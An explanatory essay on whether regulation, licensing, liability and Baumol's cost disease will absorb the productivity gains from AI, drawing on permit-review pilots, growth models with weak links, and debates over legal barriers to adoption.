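# Will Regulation and Bureaucracy Absorb the Productivity Gains from AI?

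## What it means for institutions to absorb productivity gains

Productivity gains from AI are absorbed when the time it saves leads to neither more output nor shorter working hours. Time savings are already common. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of American workers surveyed in March 2026 said they had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven tasks. Of those who had used it in the previous week, 31% said it had saved them one to two hours. Economists disagree about how much of this time will lead to higher national income or shorter working weeks. Much of the disagreement is about institutions such as hospitals, schools, insurers and city halls, and the rules they work under.

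Suppose a building-permit officer spends an hour checking each application for missing drawings and forms, and an AI tool cuts the check to fifteen minutes. Real offices are getting similar savings, though usually smaller ones. According to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology*, review times for residential permits fell by 70% in the pilot of CivCheck, a program that compares building plans with local codes and flags what is missing. In Bellevue, Washington, permit staff estimated that AI tools saved them 152 hours in one month of 2026, nearly a month's work for one full-time employee, according to the City of Bellevue's *Complete Permit Applications* (2026).

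The officer can turn the forty-five minutes into more output by taking the next application. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) cites an analysis of apartment projects in Los Angeles, which estimated that 25% faster approvals could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24%. The potential gain is therefore large, and most of it falls outside the permit office.

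The city can also employ fewer officers. Denver introduced CivCheck as its planning department cut 59 budgeted positions, leaving 251, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits*. This does not show that the software replaced anyone, since a department losing staff for other reasons would also have reason to buy it.

Officers may instead do the same job better. Honolulu made clear to its vendor that it was not looking to replace staff. Its planning director, Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, wanted planners to spend less time sending back incomplete applications and more time meeting developers. An hour of good advice may be worth a great deal to a builder, but it does not increase the number of permits issued.

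Institutions can also absorb productivity gains by adding paperwork. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, on its test of the same program, describes interviews with twenty homebuilders, architects and other outsiders, some of whom feared "just another hurdle" in an already long process. Honolulu has since made the step compulsory. From 1 September 2026, eligible residential applicants must complete the CivCheck pre-application before they can submit anything. So far the extra step seems to save time. In early 2026, applications that went through CivCheck reached a decision in 32.5 days on average, against 73 days for the others. But the comparison is between groups of only 19 and 17 applications, and the applicants who chose to use the tool before it was compulsory may have been better organised.

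In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. It is unclear from their answers whether those other tasks were worth doing.

### Two measures of productivity

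Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs together, labour and capital included. In the handbook pages of its Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the United States government connects the two roughly as follows:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × improvement in the skill mix of the workforce)

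Denver, for example, agreed to pay around $4.6 million over five years for its AI plan-review platform. If planners get through the same applications in fewer hours, labour productivity rises, but total factor productivity rises by less because the platform is also an input.

Speeding up one task need not change either number much. Suppose the completeness check takes a quarter of the officer's 40-hour week. Cutting that time by three quarters frees 7.5 hours, and if the officer spends all of them handling more applications, output per hour rises by 23%. Even if the check took no time at all, output per hour would rise by only 33%, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

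The same thing happens to the office as a whole. Seattle modelled what CivCheck would have done to past applications if builders had fixed every error it found. Intake screening, which checks that an application is complete, would have dropped from a median of 54.5 days to 29 with the checks in the pilot, or to 8 if the tool covered every check. Plan review, in which about six teams examine the design in parallel, would have dropped only from 161 days to 146, or to 117 if the tool covered every check. Shortening one team's review shortens the total only if that team is holding up the rest. These figures are also in calendar days, so a builder can get a permit a month sooner without any change in the hours that city staff work.

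Gains can also be lost at several points between the office and the national accounts, which Allas, in *AI and productivity*, calls a "ladder of leakage". A worker may take the saved time as slack, or a team may keep its old division of roles. Often the savings are too small and scattered for a manager to change headcount. For example, new planning software in England saves officers in the London borough of Lambeth 35 minutes on each householder application, according to *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025), which MHCLG Digital wrote for the housing ministry. Savings of that size are hard to turn into a change in staffing or budgets. Across the economy, efficient firms win customers from inefficient ones only slowly.

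Another obstacle is that nobody properly measures a permit office's output. American statisticians estimate the output of general government mainly from what its employees earn, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves the sector out of its main productivity figures. If Honolulu issued the same permits with half the staff, the official estimate of the office's output would fall along with the payroll. The improvement could show up in productivity statistics only through its effect on builders.

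### Cost disease

Even a gain that a firm captures in full can fade at the level of the whole economy. The explanation comes from *Performing Arts*, William J. Baumol and William G. Bowen's (1966) study of why orchestras and theatres were under constant financial pressure. They traced the pressure to the technology of live performance. Four musicians playing a 45-minute Schubert quartet put in three hours of labour, as they did in Schubert's day, while output per hour in the American economy had been growing by roughly 2% a year for half a century.

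A car maker can raise wages by 2% and sell cars at the old price, provided each worker makes 2% more cars. A concert hall can't offset raises this way, but it still has to give them because its skilled musicians could earn a living some other way. Matthew Guerrieri, in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, calls lower pay "pretty much a death knell" for professional performance. So the cost of a concert rises relative to the cost of a car, and it rises faster when car makers' productivity grows faster. This is called cost disease, or the Baumol effect. Services whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive because their wages must keep up with pay in sectors that improve faster. The economist Peter Albin pointed out that the argument applies equally to live teaching. Economists now extend it to other sectors where output per hour has grown little for decades,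 such as nursing, construction and public administration, and growth theorists have built models on it.

The term "cost disease" is a little misleading. Inside the Arts' *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease* cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's calculation that the 2.66 hours of labour in a Beethoven quartet cost about $3 at the average wage of 1826 and about $70 at a wage of $26.44. The players are no less efficient, but their time costs more because an hour of work elsewhere now produces much more, which also means that society can better afford to pay them. Even slow sectors can become more productive. Baumol later noted, in a passage reproduced in the Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, that Mozart needed six days to travel from Vienna to a concert in Frankfurt, a trip that now takes six hours.

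### Compliance work and red tape

Institutions can absorb productivity gains without bad rules, or any rules at all. Where there are rules, they can absorb gains through compliance work, the labour people spend on meeting rules and proving that they met them, whether or not the rules are worth having. Examples include an architect filling in a drainage form and a bank clerk filing a copy of a customer's passport. Estimates of the amount of compliance work depend heavily on what is counted. Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used data on occupations and their tasks to estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. Morikawa (2025) asked Japanese workers directly and arrived at nearly 20% of all labour input. This gap is about fifteenfold, which is probably too large to be explained by differences between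 the two countries alone.

Red tape is a narrower and more contentious idea. The standard academic definition comes from Barry Bozeman, who in 1993 defined it as rules that remain in force and impose a burden but do nothing to serve their purpose. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) explains that Bozeman distinguished "rules born bad" from "good rules gone bad", which were once useful. Later researchers found his test hard to apply because it classes every procedure as either useful or useless. A more practical definition is procedures, documents and approvals whose burden outweighs the protection they give, though people will reasonably disagree about particular cases.

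In Seattle, CivCheck flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey, which the city normally requires on certain sites, including steep ones. City staff had waived the survey in all four cases. One of the lots did have steep slopes, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement, and the geotechnical team agreed that the slope was irrelevant. Requiring the survey there would have been red tape, even though the same requirement protects hillside houses from landslides.

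Many rules provide benefits that people would miss. Kaufman's *Red Tape*, the classic defence of such rules, lists protection from tainted food, shoddy products and unfair labour practices, and a safety net for the old and the disabled. He argues that what one person calls red tape protects someone else. Fair treatment also requires paperwork, and much of what looks like duplication began as a safeguard. A 1977 review of the book, now in the Cato Institute's archive, extends Kaufman's reasoning, adding that citizens want controls on each other and, because they distrust government, also want hearings, published proceedings and officials who watch other officials.

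### Three routes of absorption

Commentators often conflate three possibilities. Slow sectors may take a larger share of all work, law or liability may prevent the use of AI, or people may spend the freed time on new administrative work. Each would affect the statistics differently.

The first mechanism is the growth of sectors where productivity rises slowly. Suppose AI raises output per hour in bookkeeping, but demand for bookkeeping rises less. People who would have become bookkeepers then find jobs in care homes and schools instead. Care becomes more expensive relative to bookkeeping and takes a growing share of employment and spending. National productivity therefore grows more slowly than productivity in the fastest-improving industries, even though no industry is doing worse than before and nobody is wasting time.

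Legal barriers, by contrast, show up as low use of a tool that works. A statute may reserve a decision for a licensed professional, or an employer may fear a lawsuit. Time per task then stays the same in the protected occupation while similar work elsewhere speeds up, so the useful comparison is between places or professions with different rules. The Danish data show a faint version of this. Only about 6% of employers in the surveyed occupations prohibited chatbots outright in late 2024, but bans persisted in work with sensitive data, such as financial advice, and in legal work, where factual accuracy matters most. Employers set these bans themselves, perhaps as much out of ordinary caution as because of the law.

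When new administrative work absorbs the gains from AI, people use the tool heavily and spend less time on each document, but total hours do not fall because there are more documents, longer ones, or more people checking them. Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available, is a popular version of this idea. Signs of it would include more forms and reports per house built or patient treated, and a rising share of pay going to compliance work. As a baseline, *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD working paper, puts that share at 4.0% of American wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. Because this measure is built up from occupations, it captures a newly hired compliance officer more easily than a nurse whose notes have doubled in length, so it could miss part of the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about tasks directly. They found that 35% of the new work created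 by AI was quality review or ethics and compliance, and that 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots, largely monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Only a minority of workers reported any new tasks.

All three would look the same in national productivity figures, as slower growth than demonstrations of AI had led people to expect. They can also occur together in a single building project. Construction is a textbook example of a slow sector, and it needs permits. D'Amico, Soltas and Wang (2026), in *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?*, tracked new housing in 60 American cities from 2000 to 2025 and found that permitting times had risen steadily. But permits accounted for only 30 to 43% of the gap between the slowest and fastest cities. The rest came from construction time, which faster permitting would not change.

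### Four positions

People who expect cost disease to dominate think that sectors with slow productivity growth will determine the pace of overall growth, however good AI becomes at everything else. Others think that regulation, licensing and liability will keep AI out of much of the work it could already do. More sceptical observers think that organisations will adopt AI but spend the time it saves on new checks, records and reports. Optimists reply that AI will make red tape far less work, since much of it consists of reading rules and filling in forms.

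## The cost disease argument that slow sectors set the pace

People who expect slow sectors to limit the gains from AI rely on a model from Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). Baumol wanted to explain why American cities were so short of money, and why mayors who took office to cut waste never found enough savings. Cities spend most of their money on schools, police, hospitals, social services and inspections, and Baumol argued that all of these suffer from cost disease, however well the mayor runs them.

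### Baumol's two-sector model

Baumol sorted activities by the role labour plays in them. People buying an air conditioner do not care how many hours of work it took, so manufacturers can cut those hours year after year. In teaching, the teacher's time is much of what families are paying for. A school that doubles its class sizes doubles its measured output per teacher, but most parents would say the school had got worse. Baumol treated the difference between the two kinds of activity as a matter of degree.

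The model has two sectors and only one input, labour. Output per worker stays constant in the slow sector and grows at a steady rate r in the fast one. Workers can change sectors, so both sectors pay the same wage, which rises as fast as productivity in the fast sector. The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker:

cost in the slow sector = (W ÷ A) × e^(rt)

cost in the fast sector = W ÷ B

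Here W is the initial wage, A and B are the initial output per worker in the slow and fast sectors, and t is the number of years. The cost of a lesson therefore rises without limit, while the cost of an air conditioner stays the same.

If customers keep spending the same proportion of their income on each product, the slow sector keeps its share of the workforce, but its output shrinks to almost nothing relative to the fast sector's. Baumol thought this was already happening to theatres, hand-made furniture and stately homes. Growth continues at a steady rate in this case because the fast sector also keeps its share of workers.

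Some services are harder to give up. Baumol expected families to go on paying rising university fees, since more and more good jobs required a degree. If people want the two products in fixed proportions, workers have to keep moving into the slow sector until almost everyone works there. The growth rate of the whole economy is then

r ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt))

where K is the number of slow-sector workers for each fast-sector worker at the start. With an even split and 2% productivity growth in the fast sector, the economy grows by 1% a year at first, by about 0.5% after fifty years and by about 0.2% after a century.

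Suppose, for example, that an economy has 100 workers and two products, goods and lessons, which people consume in equal amounts. Each worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 make goods and 50 teach. Then AI raises the output of each goods worker tenfold, while teaching stays as it was. If nobody changed jobs, there would be 500 units of goods and still only 50 lessons. To keep the amounts equal, about 41 goods workers become teachers. With 9 people making goods and 91 teaching, the economy produces about 91 units of each, only 1.8 times as much as before.

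Another tenfold improvement in the factories would raise output to 99 units of each, a gain of 9%. Even infinitely productive factories could not raise output above 100 units of each, twice the starting level, because only 100 people are available to teach.

A lesson now costs as much as ten units of goods, because a teacher could have made ten units in the same time. Lessons therefore take up 91% of all spending, up from half. This happens in an example with no regulators, licensing boards or wasted time, and with teachers working exactly as well as before, though a finance minister might think the education system was out of control. Baumol similarly attributed retailing's slow productivity growth to "neither mismanagement nor lack of ingenuity".

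Jobs can also change quickly while growth is slow. In the example, four out of five goods workers have to find a new occupation, although total output less than doubles.

### The ceiling on output

Few real products have to be combined in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one task or good can replace another. When s is zero, neither can replace the other, as with the goods and lessons above. When s is one, spending shares stay constant when prices change. When s is between zero and one, people buy relatively less of whatever has become more expensive but still spend a larger share of their income on it.

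Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy to begin with. AI then takes over a share a of them and performs these in unlimited quantities, while people continue to do the rest. If s is below one, output can rise at most by the factor

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

This gain has two parts. Workers whose tasks AI has taken over can move into the remaining tasks, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − a) times as many workers. When s is near zero, that is the whole gain. When s is higher, people can also use the abundant tasks to replace some of the scarce ones, which multiplies output by a further (1 − a)^(−s/(1 − s)).

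The highest possible output, as a multiple of the starting level, is as follows:

| Share of tasks automated | s near 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

These are limits on the level of output, so growth could still be fast for a while as the economy approaches them. Doubling output in twenty years would mean growth of 3.5% a year. The ceiling also depends heavily on s. At s = 0.75, automating half the tasks could raise output up to 16-fold, and at s = 1 or above there is no ceiling.

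### Evidence from American industries

*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus 2008) tested Baumol's account on American industry data from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices. Their real output fell relative to the rest of the economy, but their share of nominal output grew, and this shift lowered national productivity growth. Economists disagree about how much regulation also raised prices in sectors such as health care.

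Customers therefore bought relatively less of the more expensive services, but they did not spend a smaller share of their money on them. This is consistent with a value of s between zero and one, and it suggests that the fixed proportions in the example with goods and lessons exaggerate the problem. Rising incomes may also explain part of the shift, since people tend to want more schooling and medical care as they get richer.

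Computers provide another test, closer to AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers earned about 4.3% of American business income around 2000 and only about 3.0% in recent years, even as computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, as saying that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at around 2% a year.

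### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's argument to AI in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated AI as the latest stage of about 200 years of automation. In their model, the slow part of the economy is the set of tasks that people still have to do, which may be found in any industry. As machines make the other tasks cheap, growth comes to depend on progress in the essential tasks that are hard to improve. But they also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, because no slow tasks would remain to limit it.

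Growth economists often call such bottlenecks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects the large gains to come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

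Jones and Tonetti estimate how much weak links matter. They set s at 0.3, in line with a review of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. In their model these estimates are an upper bound on s, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. If AI could do all the work of the software industry with infinite productivity, GDP in their model would rise by about 2% if s were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3, since software makes up about 2% of the American economy.

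Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of GDP. The same calculation for all of that work gives a rise in output of less than a fifth, whereas the general formula would allow output to rise to about 1.8 times its starting level for the same share. Most of the difference arises because Jones and Tonetti hold the rest of the economy fixed in this exercise, so the people whose work AI takes over do not move into other jobs. Their result is therefore closer to an estimate of the immediate effect than of the eventual one.

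Both calculations also assume that AI takes on no new tasks, whereas most past growth came from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost. Gains from better tractors and faster calculators would have faced the same limit as the factories in the example.

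Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the slower one, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. In the faster one, the whole economy automates at the speed of the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060, which presumably means the model is no longer a useful guide. But if a small share of essential tasks always needs people, growth in both futures eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year.

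The historical estimates are rougher than these figures suggest. Nobody has kept a record of which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when machines took over each one. If businesses automated at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### Europe and public budgets

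The economist Luis Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* that cost disease will hit Europe harder than other regions because so much of its economy consists of in-person services. By 2030 one in four EU citizens will be over 65, and officials project that age-related public spending will rise from 25% of GDP to 29% by 2070. Tourism accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of GDP in Spain, Italy and Greece. Governments employ roughly a fifth of European workers, many of them teachers, police officers and health workers. If AI raises pay elsewhere, employers in these sectors will have to match it without a comparable gain in output. Governments would then have to raise taxes, cut services or run larger deficits.

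Tourism fits this argument less well than elderly care does, because foreign visitors pay for much of it. If hotel stays in Greece become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, Greeks can import more goods for each visitor they receive. Foreign visitors then bear part of the rising cost, as long as they keep coming. Europeans pay for elderly care themselves, largely through taxes.

Garicano also blames strict employment protection and rules that require human oversight of machines. These legal barriers could hold back AI in fast sectors as easily as in slow ones. His point about care workers and teachers would apply even if Europe repealed them all.

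*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the 27 EU countries to estimate how automation affects government budgets. In its main scenario, machines take over an additional 5% of tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, which makes the economy grow by 12%. If public services expand in line with what people want, government deficits widen by nearly one percentage point of national value added. Cost disease accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of this. Almost all the rest comes from taxes, because automation shifts income from wages to capital, which European governments tax more lightly.

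So Garicano may well be right that AI-driven growth could worsen public finances, but cost disease is a minor reason in this scenario. It would presumably matter more over several decades, or if public services fell much further behind than Bastani and colleagues assume.

The outcome also depends on what voters ask for. If governments kept public services at their present level in real terms, deficits would shrink by 1.5 points. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to fiscal pressure, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Deficits could also shrink if pensions and other benefits rose with prices or wages instead of GDP, though pensioners would then receive a shrinking share of national income.

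### Replies to the argument

In later work, including his 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, Baumol argued that a society with rising productivity can afford its slow services even as they become more expensive. In the example, lessons come to cost ten times as much relative to goods, yet people end up with 82% more of both.

Paying for these services is harder in practice, because the people who need them may not be those whose income has risen. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review, discusses what should happen when poorer households can no longer afford some services. One answer is for governments to provide the services, but taxes then have to take a growing share of income. Baumol pointed out in 1967 that no city can keep raising its tax rates on its own, because firms and better-off residents can leave.

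Another reply is that growth statistics understate the gains. Coey (2025) argues this using a model with houses and computer code. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. When code becomes almost free, its share of spending falls towards zero, and so does its contribution to measured growth, however much code people use. An economy could therefore record no growth even after becoming far richer.

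This is a good reason not to interpret a model's prediction of zero growth as a recession, but it does less to remove the ceiling on gains. As long as s stays fixed below one, living standards follow the same formula as output, so at s = 0.5, automating half the tasks could make people at most four times better off. To exceed that limit, AI would have to provide new things that official figures measure badly, just as those figures mismeasured the gains from electric light.

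Substitutes are a more serious problem for the argument, because they can change s itself. Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with a very large gain in productivity. Few people today would say that a shortage of string quartets limits how much music they hear. Coey adds that the more expensive a slow service becomes, the more a firm can earn by inventing an alternative.

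In the table, raising s from near zero to 0.5 doubles the ceiling when half of all tasks are automated, and no further improvement in the automated tasks could do that. But a substitute has to be good enough for people to accept it. Recorded lectures have been available for decades, and students still pay to attend universities.

The most important reply for forecasts is about speed. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), AI researchers expect large effects within years or decades, while economists expect much smaller ones, largely because they see weak links as a serious constraint. The ceiling formula helps show where they disagree. If AI takes over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises annually by that percentage divided by (1 − s). Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about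 1.7% of their remaining human tasks a year since 1950. With s at 0.3, this raises the ceiling by about 2.4% a year, which is close to the actual growth of output per hour.

By the same arithmetic, growth of 20% a year would require the share of tasks that people do to halve about every five years. Garicano cites models from the research group Epoch AI in which growth exceeds 20% once AI has automated roughly 30% of tasks. If automation stopped at 30%, output could rise by only about two-thirds under the formula, a limit that growth of 20% a year would reach within three years. Such forecasts therefore depend on AI continuing to take over new tasks far faster than in any of the historical estimates.

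Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, think explosive growth is possible. In their model, better technology in one field of research speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they assume full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

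This does not contradict the finding that unlimited software would add only 2% to GDP, because Jones and Tonetti considered a case in which the software industry becomes infinitely productive and nothing else improves. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research makes later research more productive, so the gains spread and build on one another.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research alone could accelerate in this way with a fixed number of researchers and computers. He derives the same ceiling as above for research output. The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more research tasks, but the same computers then have to cover more work, so AI must also need less computing power to run. Using data on recent progress, he finds that both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. The greater source of doubt is how quickly the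 computing power needed to run AI falls. Even if AI research did accelerate, the acceleration would still have to reach hospitals and building sites to have the same effect on the whole economy.

Economists also disagree about whether any weak links will remain in the long run. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Bara replies that physical tasks may be an exception, because moving about and handling objects is easy for people but takes machines enormous amounts of computation. In his numerical example, computers take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Neither date is reliable, because Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10^22 operations per second but uses the same number in the example as a yearly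 total.

Jones and Tonetti give their own list of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

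## The argument that regulation and liability keep AI out

Cost disease makes some services more expensive regardless of the law. Other commentators blame the law. They think AI could already do much of the work of doctors, lawyers and officials, but that rules about who may do this work and who is liable for mistakes prevent it from doing so.

### Andreessen's argument

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in his March 2023 essay *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he cofounded, invests in technology companies, many of which would profit from lighter rules. The essay starts from a chart of inflation-adjusted price changes in about a dozen sectors. Televisions, software and mobile phone services have become cheaper, while education, health care and housing have become much more expensive.

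Andreessen attributes the split to regulation. He argues that new technology lowers prices and raises quality every year where companies are free to use it, but that occupational licensing, official price-setting and rules that favour incumbents make innovation "virtually forbidden" in the expensive sectors. Because prices rise in regulated sectors and fall elsewhere, the regulated sectors take up more of the economy each year, and Andreessen expects their share to reach 99%. AI would then be illegal almost everywhere, so it could not cause mass unemployment even if the Luddites were right about machines. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen*, traces the idea to a 2017 conference, where Andreessen warned that slow sectors would "eat the economy".

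Cost disease would produce much the same chart, though. In the earlier example, lessons became ten times as expensive relative to goods without any regulation, so rising prices alone don't prove that the law is the cause.

A growing share of spending does not guarantee jobs either. A hospital that raises its charges every year can take up more of the economy without adding staff. Andreessen's conclusion holds only if people who lose office jobs can find work in the regulated sectors, and licences make that harder.

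Andreessen's later statements are more cautious about jobs. In *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor* (Burleigh, 2025), he says employment will change far more slowly than people fear, because many American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service. He also says that if AI did destroy jobs on a huge scale, prices would collapse, and things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny. These claims are compatible, but the cheap products would come from the sectors open to technology, so someone who lost an office job might get free software and still face rising rents and hospital bills.

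### How the law keeps AI out

Licences reserve tasks for people with a particular qualification. In August 2025 Illinois applied this principle to AI with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they may not let it conduct therapy with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it writes before using it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

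Lawyers have had similar protection for much longer. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes state laws that forbid anyone without a licence to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's case, which is a felony in some states. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose by default because they never respond. New York lets them respond by ticking boxes on a form, and the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill it in. Upsolve won a court order protecting the volunteers from the state's rules, but an appeals court threw the order out because the judge had applied the wrong legal test.

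A developer offering the same help through a chatbot has reason to worry, because it is unclear how these laws apply to software. LegalZoom, which automates routine documents such as trademark filings, has faced legal action on these grounds in at least four states since 2011.

Licensing requirements can also apply outside the traditional professions. *Human by Law*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a federal court ruling that upheld North Carolina's restrictions on drone operators. The state treated their maps and models as surveying, which requires a licence there.

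Other products need a regulator's approval before anyone can sell them. In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally regulated as a medical device. Its maker usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective, or equivalent to a device already on the market. A significant change can require another review, which is awkward for products built on AI models that developers replace every few months.

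The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from FDA review, provided that those professionals can check the basis of its advice. In January 2026 the FDA issued looser guidance on which tools qualify. For tools that do, doctors check the advice at each use instead of the FDA checking the software before sale.

Staffing rules set the minimum number of people who must be present. California requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. If AI halved the time nurses spent on records, the hospital would still need the same number of nurses on the ward, though the patients might get better care. Similarly, a federal rule requires two pilots in an airline cockpit, even if AI could do more of their work.

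A sign-off rule specifies only who must make a decision. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional make any health insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some that determine who gets public benefits. Monge (2026) argues in *Government is a messy job* that AI is already capable of processing benefit claims, but that the law still holds a public official accountable for each decision.

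Rules that require a person to sign off on decisions may preserve little human work. An official who spent thirty seconds on each claim could sign off 960 in an eight-hour day. Whether sign-off slows AI down depends on how carefully the law or the official's employer requires each claim to be checked.

Liability gives people a reason to check AI's work, even though it doesn't forbid using AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer can have AI draft a brief in a minute but still has to look up every case. EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It counts software as a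 product, so people harmed by a defect need not prove that the maker was negligent.

How much a firm checks AI work depends on how much it stands to lose from errors. Suppose a check costs a firm $50, one AI draft in a hundred contains a serious error, and each error costs the client $20,000. If the check catches every error, it prevents an average loss of $200 per draft, so it is worth doing. But a firm that had to pay only $2,000 of the client's loss would save an average of just $20 per draft, less than the $50 cost, so it would rather skip the check.

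If AI improved until only one draft in a thousand contained an error, it would make sense for a firm to stop checking drafts even if it had to pay for all the losses the errors caused. The burden of liability can therefore shrink as AI becomes more reliable, but a legally required nurse-to-patient ratio stays the same until somebody changes the law.

### Checking as the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of growth on the cost of checking AI's work. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They argue that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could judge the results in seconds. AI may do long, complicated projects cheaply, but the results may be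 too expensive for anyone to verify.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI for such projects anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk. Measured output would rise while undetected errors accumulated. Catalini and colleagues fear that weak liability will lead companies to adopt unreliable AI, whereas Andreessen fears that the law will block useful AI.

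They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work, because senior staff learned their judgement by doing routine work as juniors, and AI is taking over that work. Using one AI system to check another may give false confidence, since both can miss the same errors.

Their conclusion depends on checking staying expensive, and whether it does will vary by field. Formal verification already lets a computer prove that some AI-written code meets its specification. A person still has to decide what the specification should be, but doesn't have to read every line. There is no comparable way to check a therapist's advice.

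Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on their earlier review of about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who is likely to commit a crime. Most of these tools used decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to test, because nobody can foresee every situation in which a complex model will run.

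One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical records company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

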